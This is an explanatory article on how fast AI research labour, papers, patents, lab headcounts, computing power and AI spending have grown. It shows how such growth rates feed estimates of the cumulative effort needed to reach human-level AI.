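# The growth of AI research effort and the labour needed to reach human-level AI

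## What the question is and why growth rates matter to it

The growth of AI research effort is the yearly increase in the labour people put into developing artificial intelligence. Forecasters use it to estimate how much more work it will take to reach AI that matches people at nearly everything. The field employs many times more people than it did twenty years ago, so a forecaster who counts only calendar years misses the difference between the amount of work done in the past twenty years and the amount that will be done in the next twenty.

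The number of published papers gives a rough idea of the scale. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson preferred a 2019 source in which the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had risen by an average of 11.4 percent a year for twenty years. At that rate, yearly output grows almost ninefold over the period. If the number of researchers grew at the same rate, which is a guess, and continues to do so, the next twenty years will contain nearly nine times as much labour as the last twenty. Even if the field stopped growing, the next twenty years would contain about two and a half times as much.

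### The terms

Research effort is the labour that goes into AI research in a year. It is measured in researcher-years, where one researcher-year is one researcher working for one year, so a laboratory of 200 researchers supplies 200 researcher-years annually. Cumulative effort is the total number of researcher-years worked up to a given date, which Davidson calls "total researcher-years so far". The two differ as an annual salary differs from lifetime earnings, and confusing them causes serious errors in this subject.

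The unit is crude. It gives a first-year doctoral student the same weight as the inventor of a widely used method, and Davidson says a growth rate for researchers would ideally control for their quality. It also counts only people, so it would leave out any labour supplied by AI systems that do research.

Human-level AI means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task a person can, at no greater cost. This is close to Davidson's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). A single program could meet that definition, and so could a collection of narrower programs that together cover the tasks. A system that outperforms specialists at some tasks but fails at many others is not human-level, and neither is one that can do an accountant's job only with computing that costs more than the accountant charges.

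Current hardware means the chips and total computing power that exist at a stated date, on the assumption that neither grows afterwards. This assumption is meant to separate the effects of research labour from those of better hardware, not to predict that hardware will stop improving. The machines available to researchers have improved in almost every year of the field's history. By Davidson's figures, the price of a computation fell by a factor of a hundred billion between 1956 and 2020. The record of past progress therefore reflects both researchers' labour and better machines. The question of how much labour human-level AI would take on current hardware is about what researchers could do if their work continued to accumulate but the hardware stayed the same. The phrase needs a date because the hardware of 2012 and the hardware of 2026 are very different starting points.

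### The claim and the inference

The claim that AI research effort has grown faster than the world economy is about the past, so better records of headcounts, papers and payrolls would settle it. Inferring from this growth how much more labour is needed to reach human-level AI also requires an assumption about how progress responds to labour.

The growth rate of AI research effort is not enough to determine whether the labour remaining before human-level AI is modest or enormous, because that also depends on how progress relates to effort. If every researcher-year adds the same amount of progress, a field that has grown fast could match all its past progress within a few years at its present size, since it did most of its work recently. If progress instead comes in equal steps each time cumulative effort doubles, a field with the same growth rate needs as much labour for its next step as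 for everything it has done before, and a handful of steps takes many times the labour done so far.

### From a growth rate to a total of past work

One piece of arithmetic underlies all of this. Let *E* be the research effort of the present year and *g* the rate at which effort has been growing, written as a fraction, so that 20 percent is 0.2. Last year's effort was then *E* divided by 1 + *g*, the effort of the year before was *E* divided by (1 + *g*) squared, and so on backwards. The terms shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite, however far back it runs:

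$$\frac{E}{1+g}+\frac{E}{(1+g)^2}+\frac{E}{(1+g)^3}+\dots=\frac{E}{g}$$

Cumulative effort up to the start of this year equals this year's effort divided by the growth rate. At 20 percent growth, all past effort in the field equals 5 years of work at the present level, while at 3 percent growth it equals about 33 years.

| Growth per year | Growth over 20 years | Time to double | Cumulative effort, in years of present effort | Share of it from the last 20 years |
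|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.8 times | 23 years | 33 | 45% |
| 10% | 6.7 times | 7.3 years | 10 | 85% |
| 20% | 38 times | 3.8 years | 5 | 97% |

The result does not depend on the number of researchers. Someone who counts only half the people in the field each year will halve both *E* and cumulative effort but still get the ratio between them right. This is a large part of why the debate relies on growth rates. Nobody has a good census of AI researchers over several decades. The sources Davidson reviewed offered headcounts at single moments, conference attendance and numbers of papers, but none reported how fast the number of researchers had grown. The growth rates they suggested ran from 3 to 21 percent a year, nearly the full span of the table, and the ratio depends heavily on which rate is right.

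The formula also assumes steady growth, so it can mislead when growth has recently sped up. If a field grew at 5 percent a year for a very long time and then at 20 percent for the last five years, using the recent rate gives past work equal to 5 years of effort at the present level. The true figure is 11, because the long slow period left more work behind it than steady 20 percent growth would have. The starting date matters less, and only when growth is slow. Historians usually date AI research from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth. If effort had grown at 3 percent a year since then, with none before, the total would be 29 years' worth instead of 33. At 20 percent, leaving out the years before 1956 makes no visible difference.

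Economists use nearly the same formula when their records of research spending begin too late to show how much knowledge had already built up. *Centrality in Production Networks and International Technology Diffusion* (2023), a study of how technology spreads between countries, estimates an industry's initial stock of research by dividing its yearly spending by the growth rate plus a depreciation rate of 15 percent, the assumed rate at which knowledge goes out of date. With this depreciation, past research equals about 2.9 years of present effort at 20 percent growth and 5.6 years at 3 percent, so the nearly sevenfold difference without depreciation shrinks to about twofold. Cumulative effort follows the convention of counting every past researcher-year in full, which amounts to a depreciation rate of zero. It is an open question whether a year spent on hand-written rules for expert systems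 in the 1980s brought human-level AI as much closer as a year spent on neural networks in the 2020s, but in a fast-growing field the early years weigh so little that the answer hardly affects the total.

### Doublings and logarithms

When quantities grow by large factors, it is easier to count doublings than units. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 8,000 takes three doublings, and so does going from a million to eight million, although the second increase adds a thousand times as many researcher-years. The base-2 logarithm of a ratio is the number of doublings in it, which is 3 for a factor of 8 and about 10 for a factor of 1,000. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, every doubling has the same height, and growth at a constant percentage rate appears as a straight line.

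The doubling time in years is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of 1 + *g*, where *g* is the annual growth rate. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives nearly the same answer when growth is slow (about 23 years at 3 percent) and a slightly low one when growth is fast.

While growth stays steady, cumulative effort is *E* divided by a constant, so it grows at the same rate as *E* and doubles in the same time. Every calendar year then adds the same percentage to it, as Davidson points out and uses. This holds only while the growth continues. If a field that has grown at 20 percent a year stops growing and keeps its present staff, its past effort equals 5 years of work at the present level. The first doubling of cumulative effort then takes 5 years, the next takes 10, the one after that 20, and the tenth more than 2,500. Had the field kept growing, all ten would have taken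 38 years. A forecast that measures progress in doublings therefore depends heavily on its assumptions about future hiring.

### The world economy as a yardstick

The usual benchmark for fast growth is the output of the world economy. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) published its latest forecasts in October, in its *World Economic Outlook* (2026). It expects output to grow by 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027, after 3.5 percent in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). An economy growing at 3.1 percent a year doubles in about 23 years.

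In June the World Bank (2026) gave lower figures, putting growth at 2.9 percent for 2025 and forecasting 2.5 percent for 2026, a rate at which output would double in 28 years. Much of the gap comes from how each institution weights countries. The IMF's headline figure values output by what money buys locally, which gives more weight to poorer countries, and those have been growing faster. In April the IMF (2026) reported 2025 growth as 3.4 percent on this measure and 2.9 percent at market exchange rates, which matches the World Bank's figure. A round 3 percent is close enough for the argument about AI research, since 2.5 or 3.5 percent would also be far below 20 percent.

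The comparison is slightly uneven because world output is measured in money and research effort in labour. If a field spent a constant share of world output and its salaries rose with average incomes, its number of researchers would grow by less than 3 percent a year. Davidson uses a closer comparison, the effective number of researchers in all American research and development, which grew by an average of 4.3 percent a year between 1930 and 2014. AI research would have grown at that rate if it had stayed a constant fraction of the American total, but the number of papers in the data he relied on grew more than twice as fast.

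If spending on a field grows at 20 percent a year while the economy grows at 3 percent, the field's share of output rises about 21-fold in two decades. A field that began with a thousandth of world output would take about 2 percent after twenty years and 45 percent after forty. Growth that fast has to slow within a few decades unless the economy speeds up, and forecasters have to decide when it will slow. Davidson's central projection has the number of AI researchers growing at 11 percent a year until 2036 and at 4 percent afterwards.

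### Who has argued over the inference

The dispute goes back at least to 2012, when Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, asked people with twenty years in AI how far their fields had come. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he used their answers to forecast that human-level AI might take centuries. Mark Xu, writing up interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, later challenged the forecast, arguing that the inputs to AI research had grown greatly over those twenty years. Davidson asked what someone should expect if they knew only the inputs and that nobody had yet built AGI, and took no view on how far the field had come.

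Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in the field, published a guide to Davidson's method. Its researchers also studied how progress responds to effort, a premise that the growth rate does not settle. Their survey of ways to measure this response, *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), starts with the simplest, which is to divide the growth rate of research output by the growth rate of research inputs.

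## How fast the number of AI researchers and papers has grown

There is no census of AI researchers, so forecasters estimate the growth of research effort from records such as papers, grants and company payrolls. The estimates differ widely. The number of AI papers has grown by 7 to 9 percent a year over long periods, while one leading laboratory has more than doubled its staff every year. The formula for cumulative effort implies that all past work in a field growing at 8 percent a year equals about twelve years of work at the present level, compared with eight months in an organisation growing at 150 percent a year.

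### Papers and patents

The newest count of papers is in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. The number of AI papers in computer science rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, or 8.8 percent a year. This was a two-and-a-half-fold increase, while the world economy, at 3 percent a year, would have grown by about 40 percent. Growth in the last year of the series was slower, at 6.3 percent. Stanford HAI identified the AI papers by taking English-language papers from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and using software to match their titles and abstracts to a list of 15,000 computer-science topics.

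At 8.8 percent a year, papers grow a little over fivefold in twenty years, against nearly ninefold at Davidson's 11.4 percent.

The number of conference papers has grown even more slowly. Much of the best-known work in AI appears at conferences, but their share of AI papers fell from 36.6 percent in 2013 to 23.8 percent in 2024. Because the total number of AI papers grew, this still implies a rise from about 37,000 conference papers to 62,000, or 4.7 percent a year. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because many recent papers sit in online repositories before a conference or journal publishes them.

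Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, assembled about five decades of data. They took papers from the "artificial intelligence" category of Web of Science, a commercial index of journals and proceedings, and patents from a search of the Espacenet database. The numbers of papers and patents each doubled about every ten years, a rate of 7.2 percent a year, while computing resources doubled about every two. The data include only one observation per decade before 2000, so they cannot show whether growth sped up or stalled in any particular year before then.

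Patents have recently grown much faster than that. Stanford HAI counts 3,866 AI patents granted worldwide in 2010 and 131,121 in 2024, a rise of 29 percent a year, though growth in the final year was only 8.2 percent. China accounts for 74 percent of the 2024 total, up from less than 20 percent a decade earlier. Outside China, patents rose from at most 3,866 to about 33,000, still at least 17 percent a year. But patent counts are a poor guide to labour, because patenting also depends on law, subsidy and company strategy, and because some patents are cited far more than others. American patents make up 12 percent of the volume but receive more than half of all citations to AI patents.

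### People, grants and payrolls

Most direct counts of people working on AI give the number for a single year. Stanford HAI publishes figures from the data firm Zeki, which identifies AI authors and inventors by their visible output, such as papers, datasets and models. In 2025, Zeki found 220,520 in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The 21 countries listed, which don't include China, have about 523,000 in total. If China's share of researchers equals its share of papers whose country of origin is known, about 29 percent, the total including China is roughly 740,000. This count is generous because it treats someone who spends a tenth of the year on AI the same as someone who works on it full-time.

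Douglas and Verstyuk needed a labour series going back to 1970, so they used the number of Americans employed as computer systems analysts and computer scientists. That number grew faster than the workforce as a whole, but its growth slowed substantially after 2000. Most people in that occupation have never done AI research, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the field, and choosing a different occupation could easily change the measured growth rate.

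Conference attendance is a rough measure of the size of the AI research community. Stanford HAI puts total attendance at the major AI conferences it tracks at 101,120 in 2025, including 26,380 at NeurIPS, the largest. This total counts someone who attends three conferences three times. Growth is harder to measure because many conferences went online or became hybrid in the early 2020s, so a growth rate across those years compares in-person attendance with online attendance, which requires no travel. Attendance at ICML, one of the largest conferences, jumped in 2021, probably because it was virtual that year.

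The best-known grant series ends in 2017. AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* (2017) found that the budget of the US National Science Foundation's Information and Intelligent Systems division grew about 9 percent a year over the 21 years to 2017. That average includes a 60 percent jump in 2003, without which growth averaged about 7 percent a year. Growth slowed to 4 percent a year between 2009 and 2017, as the budget went from 151 million dollars to a requested 207 million. Only one of the division's three programmes, Robust Intelligence, is plainly about AI.

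These figures are also in budget dollars, and when salaries rise, part of any budget increase goes to higher pay. If researchers' pay rose by 3 percent a year, budget growth of 9 percent a year would have paid for about 6 percent more researchers each year. In the last eight years, the number of researchers would have grown by only about 1 percent a year.

Data from one American division cover only a small part of public funding. Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021), in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, compared six large public funders by the acknowledgments in published papers and found that China's National Natural Science Foundation supported the most AI research. Acknowledgments could in principle be used to track funding worldwide over time, but 87 million of the 105 million papers in their collection, which covers all of science, have no funding acknowledgment.

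Company payrolls are at the other extreme. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which draws on the company's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its share sale, dated 26 October. It had fewer than 1,000 at the end of 2024, according to *Mỹ*, a report on the share sale in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. The staff therefore grew more than fivefold in 21 months, or by more than 150 percent a year.

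AI companies were already growing quickly in 2023. The Information reported that Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 that year, while OpenAI grew from 375 in February to 770. *Trends in economic inputs to AI*, a survey of the leading companies' resources, found that the number of employees at some of them was at least doubling every year.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Source and method |
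|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 2025–2027 | about 3% | IMF and World Bank estimates and forecasts |
| AI papers in computer science | 2013–2024 | 8.8% (6.3% in 2024) | Stanford HAI; software sorts papers in OpenAlex by topic |
| AI papers at conferences | 2013–2024 | 4.7% | Calculated from Stanford HAI's totals and shares |
| AI papers (history) | about 1970–2022 | 7.2% | Douglas and Verstyuk; Web of Science category |
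| AI patents granted | 2010–2024 | 29% (8.2% in 2024) | Stanford HAI; European Patent Office database |
| Distinct AI authors and inventors | 2025 | level only: 523,000 | Stanford HAI; people with visible AI output, 21 countries, without China |
| Conference attendance | 2025 | level only: 101,120 | Stanford HAI; in person and online, repeat visitors included |
| US public grants (history) | 1996–2017 | 9% (4% from 2009) | AI Impacts; budget of one NSF division |
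| Anthropic staff | end of 2024 to September 2026 | more than 150% | EconoTimes and Tiền Phong; all employees |
| Anthropic staff (history) | 2023 | about 250% | The Information; all employees |
| OpenAI staff (history) | from February 2023 | 105% in under a year | The Information; all employees |

### Faster, or far faster

The slower-growing series support the claim that the field as a whole has grown faster than the economy, but not that it has grown far faster. The number of papers has grown two to three times as fast as the economy. Davidson uses a closer comparison, the number of effective researchers in all American research and development, which grew 4.3 percent a year. AI papers grew about twice as fast as that, and conference papers hardly faster. Growth in National Science Foundation grants, adjusted for pay, falls in the same range or below it.

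A moderate difference in growth rates produces a large gap over time. Papers that double every decade multiply 32-fold in fifty years, while an economy growing at 3 percent a year multiplies about 4.4-fold. AI research has become a much larger part of the world's activity than it was in 1970. But forecasters who say that research labour has grown "far faster" than the economy, and then use a growth rate of 20 percent or more in the formula for cumulative effort, need either payroll data from the laboratories or evidence that paper counts greatly understate the number of researchers.

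### The precedent of computer chips

Research effort has grown similarly in other technologies. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, 2020) examines how much research it took to keep several technologies improving at a steady rate. Its most famous case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. That pace held for decades, but by the 2010s the research effort behind it was roughly eighteen times what it had been in the early 1970s. This is growth of about 7 percent a year, close to the long-run growth rate of AI papers.

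The economists calculated that figure by dividing spending on research and development by the wage of scientists, not by counting people, as Clancy explains in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review of the debate of the same name. The result, the "effective number of researchers", is the number of scientists the money could have hired if all of it had gone on salaries. In Clancy's example, an industry spends 20 million dollars on research in 1950, when a scientist earns 20,000 dollars a year, and 80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns 80,000. In both years it has 1,000 effective researchers. If half the money goes on laboratories and materials, the actual number of scientists is 500 both times.

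This measure is useful because company accounts go back further than headcounts, and dividing spending by wages removes the effect of rising pay. It also gives more weight to highly paid people, which may be a fair correction for quality. For AI, the problem is that the spending includes computing. If a laboratory's computing budget grows from the same size as its salary bill to four times that size, with no change in staff or pay, its effective number of researchers rises to two and a half times what it was. This inaccuracy was tolerable for chips in the 1970s, but for AI it would mix up labour and computing power, which must be kept separate to answer the question about current hardware.

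Clancy also reports an objection from Kressel, another contributor to the OECD volume in which the review appeared: much chip research aims at improvements other than packing in more transistors, such as reducing energy use. If so, some of the eighteenfold increase in effort went into improvements that Moore's law leaves out. The objection weakens the inference about how hard it became to shrink transistors, but not the finding that effort rose over forty years while Moore's law continued at the same pace.

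### What could distort the counts

If a count is too high or too low by the same proportion every year, its growth rate is still correct, as Douglas and Verstyuk note of their own broad measures. But the growth rate is distorted if what the measure includes changes over time, and this may have happened in several ways.

One problem with these counts is relabelling. When AI becomes fashionable, work that would once have been called statistics, signal processing or operations research gets called AI. If a fifth of the papers in the 2024 count would not have passed for AI in 2013, the growth of the original field falls from 8.8 to 6.6 percent a year. Stanford HAI limits the problem by keeping its main series within computer science. AI is spreading quickly outside that field. The United Nations University (UNU), summarising the same index, reports that AI-related papers in the natural sciences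 grew by 26 percent in 2025 and now make up 5.8 to 8.8 percent of research output. A chemist's work using a neural network to screen molecules is useful, but most of it adds little to the labour that goes into improving AI.

Rahkovsky and colleagues instead used citations to identify AI research. They sorted 105 million papers into about 127,000 clusters according to which papers cite which, and found 600 large clusters associated with AI. A paper's cluster depends on its references and the papers that cite it, so adding a fashionable word to its abstract does not move it into an AI cluster. They forecast extreme growth between 2020 and 2023 for 161 of the 600 clusters, about a quarter. An average growth rate for AI therefore combines a minority of rapidly expanding topics with many slower ones. A forecaster who thinks that only some of these topics lead towards human-level AI should expect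 the relevant rate to differ from the average.

By contrast, people who actually change fields do add new labour to AI, such as a physicist of any age who leaves physics to train language models.

Paper counts can still be a useful guide to the number of researchers, even though papers in most sciences have more authors than they used to, as long as the total number of papers per distinct author stays steady. Ten researchers who each write one paper alone produce ten papers, and they still produce ten if they work in pairs and each co-writes two. Clancy cites evidence that in science as a whole this ratio was remarkably stable through the twentieth century and has risen slightly since, which means the number of authors has lately grown a little more slowly than the number of papers.

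AI may differ from the average. If its teams grew by 2 percent a year without each person joining more papers, growth of 8.8 percent in papers would mean about 11 percent in people. The big laboratories also publish less than they used to. By Stanford HAI's count, 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code, and the companies behind several of the largest no longer disclose parameter counts or dataset sizes. Someone who works for two years on an unpublished training method adds to research effort but not to the number of papers. Both effects would make papers grow more slowly than research effort, which would at least partly offset the overstatement from relabelling. We cannot tell from the available counts whether they are larger or smaller than the relabelling effect.

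Rapid growth also fills a field with beginners. If nobody leaves, the share of researchers who arrived within the past five years depends only on the growth rate. It is 14 percent at 3 percent annual growth, 32 percent at 8 percent and 60 percent at 20 percent. If experience makes researchers more productive, a field with more beginners gets less work out of each researcher-year. Under steady growth the share of beginners stays constant, so this discount is the same every year and doesn't change the growth rate of total work. When growth speeds up, the share of beginners rises, and the newest researcher-years count for less than earlier ones.

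Wages are weak evidence of how workers' skill has changed. Douglas and Verstyuk found that computer scientists and systems analysts in the United States have earned a nearly constant premium over the average worker since 1970. They take this as a sign that the skill of a typical worker in the occupation has not changed much relative to other workers, but average skill could equally have fallen while demand kept pay up.

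AI is the newest distortion in paper counts. The number of papers tracks labour only if each paper takes roughly the same amount of human work, and that stops being true when software drafts text, writes code and runs experiments. Stanford HAI's series ends in 2024 with slower growth than before, so it shows no sign of a surge, but later counts will be hard to use as a measure of human labour.

Headcounts have the opposite fault because they miss work that machines do. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic's Claude models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, and that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. More code does not mean proportionally more research, so this increase is not equivalent to 45 times as many staff. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*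 reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at what an outside customer would pay, has recently been doubling about every month. If that lasted a year, their use would grow about four thousandfold. Leaving out such work was probably a small error up to about 2024, but it could be the largest error in a forecast that starts in 2026.

### The whole field or the leading laboratories

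The slow-growing series so far cover a field of hundreds of thousands of people, while the fast-growing ones cover a few companies. Which of them should count as AI research effort depends on where progress comes from, and the evidence on that is mixed. Universities produced 68 percent of AI papers in 2024 and industry 11 percent, excluding papers whose authors have no known affiliation. But of the 95 notable models of 2025, 87 came from industry and one from a university. Citations favour universities: industry contributed 17 of the hundred most-cited AI papers of 2021 and only six of those of 2024, though the drop may reflect what companies now keep secret as much as who has the ideas.

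Company headcounts are only a rough measure of research effort. Epoch AI, whose database *AI companies* collects reports of full-time permanent staff at the leading developers, warns that the figures are not directly comparable. Google's figure covers its main AI division, while OpenAI's includes many support staff whose counterparts at Google work in other departments. Companies also differ in how much work they give to contractors. The mix of jobs is changing too. In Epoch AI's *AI lab job postings*, the recent increase is concentrated in technical roles that help clients use AI. The 5,300 includes people in these roles, few of whom do research.

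Even if the research share of Anthropic's staff had halved since the end of 2024, its research staff would still have grown by about 75 percent a year. "Far faster than the economy" is an accurate description of growth at the leading laboratories.

A good part of that growth, however, comes from people moving from universities and other companies, which does not increase the number of people in the field. The laboratories are also still small compared with the rest of the field. If a field of 750,000 people grows by 8 percent in a year while another 10,000 people at the leading laboratories become 20,000, total headcount grows by 9.2 percent, only 1.2 percentage points faster than it would without the laboratories.

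The narrow count, which includes only work at the leading laboratories, implies that nearly all the effort ever made towards human-level AI has taken place in the last two or three years. Few people would accept a count that excludes the decades in which academics worked out how to train neural networks. The broad count includes too much, because it treats every paper on crop disease or traffic cameras as a step towards human-level AI. The best-supported growth rate for the broad field is 7 to 9 percent. Anyone who uses a higher rate should say which people they are leaving out, and leave the same people out of the estimate of how much labour remains.

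### The ceiling

No group can outgrow the world's supply of researchers forever, and for AI the limit is near enough to affect forecasts. UNESCO counted nearly 9 million researchers worldwide in 2018, with part-time work converted to full-time posts. A round 10 million is a reasonable assumption for today. If *N* people now do AI research, *W* is the number of researchers in all fields and *g* is the annual growth of AI research, then AI absorbs everyone after this many years:

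$$t=\frac{\ln(W/N)}{\ln(1+g)}$$

If the total supply of researchers also grows, at a rate *w*, the denominator becomes the logarithm of (1 + *g*)/(1 + *w*). The table uses three starting points. The highest, 750,000, is close to the estimate of everyone with some AI output, including people in China. The middle one, 100,000, is about the yearly attendance at the large conferences and is a rough figure for people who work almost entirely on AI. The lowest, 10,000, is a guess at the research staff of the leading laboratories.

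| AI researchers today | Doublings left | Years at 10% growth | Years at 20% growth | Years at 10%, if all research grows at 3% | Years at 20%, if all research grows at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 72 | 38 | 105 | 45 |
| 100,000 | 6.6 | 48 | 25 | 70 | 30 |
| 750,000 | 3.7 | 27 | 14 | 39 | 17 |

On the broad count, growth at 20 percent has to end within about 14 to 17 years, and growth at 10 percent within about 27 to 39. These limits depend heavily on the starting number, although it cancelled out of the ratio of past to present effort. Defining AI researchers narrowly is enough to add several decades of possible growth.

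Growth would slow well before the last year in the table, when AI would employ every researcher in the world, including those now in unrelated fields such as virology. Attracting people from other fields would take increasingly high salaries, and the recruits would be less and less suited to the work. Davidson's central projection stays below the limit. In it, the number of AI researchers grows by 11 percent a year, from 750,000 in 2026 to 2.1 million in 2036, or about 16 percent of a world total that grows by 3 percent a year. After 2036, it grows only slightly faster than the total. Anthropic's recent growth rate of 150 percent a year would reach the limit soonest. Starting from 5,300 employees, a company growing at that rate would need all 10 million of the world's researchers in about eight years.

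Countries could raise this limit by training far more researchers than they do, though a doctorate takes years and requires funding. AI systems could also supply the labour. Research effort, counting work by both people and AI, could then keep growing after the supply of people had run out, and the number of chips available to run those systems would limit how fast it grew.

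## How fast computing power and spending on AI have grown

Computing power has grown far faster than the number of people working on AI. The number of AI papers, the best long-run proxy for the number of researchers, has grown by 7 to 9 percent a year, while the computing power used to train a leading language model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A laboratory can get more computing power by spending more money or by getting more for each dollar. Computation has been getting cheaper since the 1940s without taking resources from the rest of the economy, but a budget that more than doubles every year is soon limited by the size of the economy.

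### Money and price multiply

The computing power a laboratory buys equals its spending times the number of operations a dollar buys, so the growth rates combine by multiplication:

$$1+g_C=(1+g_S)(1+g_P)$$

Computing power (*C*) equals spending (*S*) multiplied by operations per dollar (*P*). If spending doubles in a year and a dollar buys 50 percent more operations, computing power triples, which is growth of 200 percent. Adding the two growth rates would give only 150 percent, and the error grows as the rates rise.

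According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, the cost of training a frontier model has risen 3.5-fold a year, and the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold annual growth, close to the fivefold growth in training compute that the dashboard reports. The match is partly luck, because the chip figure starts in 2023 and the training figure in 2020.

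Growth by a factor of 5.2 a year is about 2.4 doublings a year. Higher spending accounts for 1.8 of these, or about three-quarters of the growth, and cheaper computation accounts for the other 0.6. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth to spending in a longer series, in which training compute grew 4.4-fold a year from 2010.

### The price of computation

The best-known long-run estimate comes from the economist William Nordhaus, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). According to AI Impacts, he compared hand calculation, mechanical calculators and microprocessors by converting their speeds into "standard operations" per second, a weighted mixture of additions and multiplications, and adjusted costs for consumer prices. He judged machines by the work they did rather than by their components, and found that prices had fallen much faster than official statistics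 showed.

Nordhaus estimated that computing performance has improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual computing, depending on the standard used. The upper figure is 45 times the lower one, but the range is only 41 to 46 doublings, or average growth of 33 to 38 percent a year over a hundred years.

The gains were very uneven over time. An earlier version of the study, Nordhaus's *The Progress of Computing* (2002), put the improvement in the century before the Second World War at perhaps tenfold. Almost all the rest came later, at an average of 55 percent a year from 1940. Growth was below 30 percent a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80 percent after 1980. Over twenty years, performance improves about 190-fold at 30 percent a year and more than 100,000-fold at 80 percent, so a forecast made in 1980 by extrapolating the previous two decades' growth would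 have been far too low.

The growth rate also depends on the kind of operation. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* found that general instructions per dollar had grown tenfold about every five years since the 1940s, or 58 percent a year. Floating-point operations per dollar took 7.7 years to grow tenfold, or 35 percent a year. The slower rate is more relevant to AI because neural networks mostly use floating-point operations, which are arithmetic on fractional numbers.

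Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, updated the record of computing costs to include new types of chip and rented cloud computing. These costs continued to fall rapidly, but the decline has slowed since the mid-2010s.

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips grew by 49 percent a year between 2023 and the end of 2025, after inflation, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. The price of an operation therefore fell by about a third each year. Epoch AI adds up the performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter and divides by what buyers paid for them, so widely sold chips count for more than rare ones.

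Davidson's long-run figure for the fall in price, from 1956 to 2020, also works out at 49 percent a year. That agreement deserves little weight, because the newer estimate covers only three years and most of the recent gain came from one change of product. Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers moved to Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips. The newer estimate also uses the peak speeds on manufacturers' data sheets, which real workloads seldom reach, and leaves out the cost of the server around the chip.

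### Spending and capacity since 2023

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), a Bank of Canada working paper last updated in June, gives the most complete recent account of spending and computing power in AI. No statistical agency records how much computing the AI industry uses, so Korinek and McKelvey started from estimates of the electricity that AI data centres in the United States consume. They used each type of chip's power rating and share of the installed stock to work out how many hours the chips ran. They then multiplied those hours by the chips' speeds to get raw computing capacity, and by hourly rental prices to get spending. The spending series therefore shows what the computing would have cost to rent, which may differ from what companies paid.

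| United States | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth in 2024 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing, billion dollars | 36.9 | 90.5 | 219.2 | 145% | 142% |
| Raw capacity, million H100-equivalents | 1.09 | 3.41 | 10.7 | 212% | 214% |
| Quality-adjusted AI output | – | – | – | 2,290% | 2,271% |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip that was the industry's standard in 2023.

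In Korinek and McKelvey's series, capacity grew 3.12-fold and spending 2.45-fold in 2024, so each dollar bought 27 percent more computing than the year before. In 2025 it bought a further 30 percent more. Both gains are well below Epoch AI's 49 percent, at least partly because the methods differ. Korinek and McKelvey measured all the chips in use, including old ones, while Epoch AI measured new purchases. Korinek and McKelvey also held the rental price of each type of chip constant, so in their series computing gets cheaper only when better chips replace older ones.

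As a check, Korinek and McKelvey made a second estimate from worldwide chip sales, which put spending growth at 291 percent in 2024 and 166 percent in 2025. They consider the two methods broadly consistent after adjusting for the difference in geography, but 291 percent is far from the first method's 145 percent for 2024. It is safe to say that spending more than doubled each year, though the exact rate is much less certain.

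Growth in the world's AI computing capacity has slowed. Epoch AI puts the average since 2022 at about 3.3-fold a year, but its *Publications* page lists an estimate, dated 18 November 2026, of 2.6-fold for the latest year. Growth in the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has also slowed, from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Counting operations also leaves out some improvements in new chips, such as faster memory. According to the same November estimate, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year in which raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

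### Why the largest growth rate measures output

Korinek and McKelvey got their figure of more than 2,000 percent a year by multiplying the growth in computing by estimates of how much more each unit of computing accomplishes, so it should not be used to estimate research effort.

For serving users, they tracked the lowest price at which customers could buy a given level of performance on standard tests. The price per token (a word or fragment of a word) fell by about 97 percent a year, but models' answers became about 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of a comparable answer fell by 94 percent, or 16-fold. With 2.45 times the spending, output rose 39-fold. For training, they used an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year, so a threefold rise in raw computing is equivalent to a nearly ninefold one. They assumed that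 computing is split equally between research and serving, and averaged 39 and 9 to get a 24-fold increase, or growth of about 2,300 percent.

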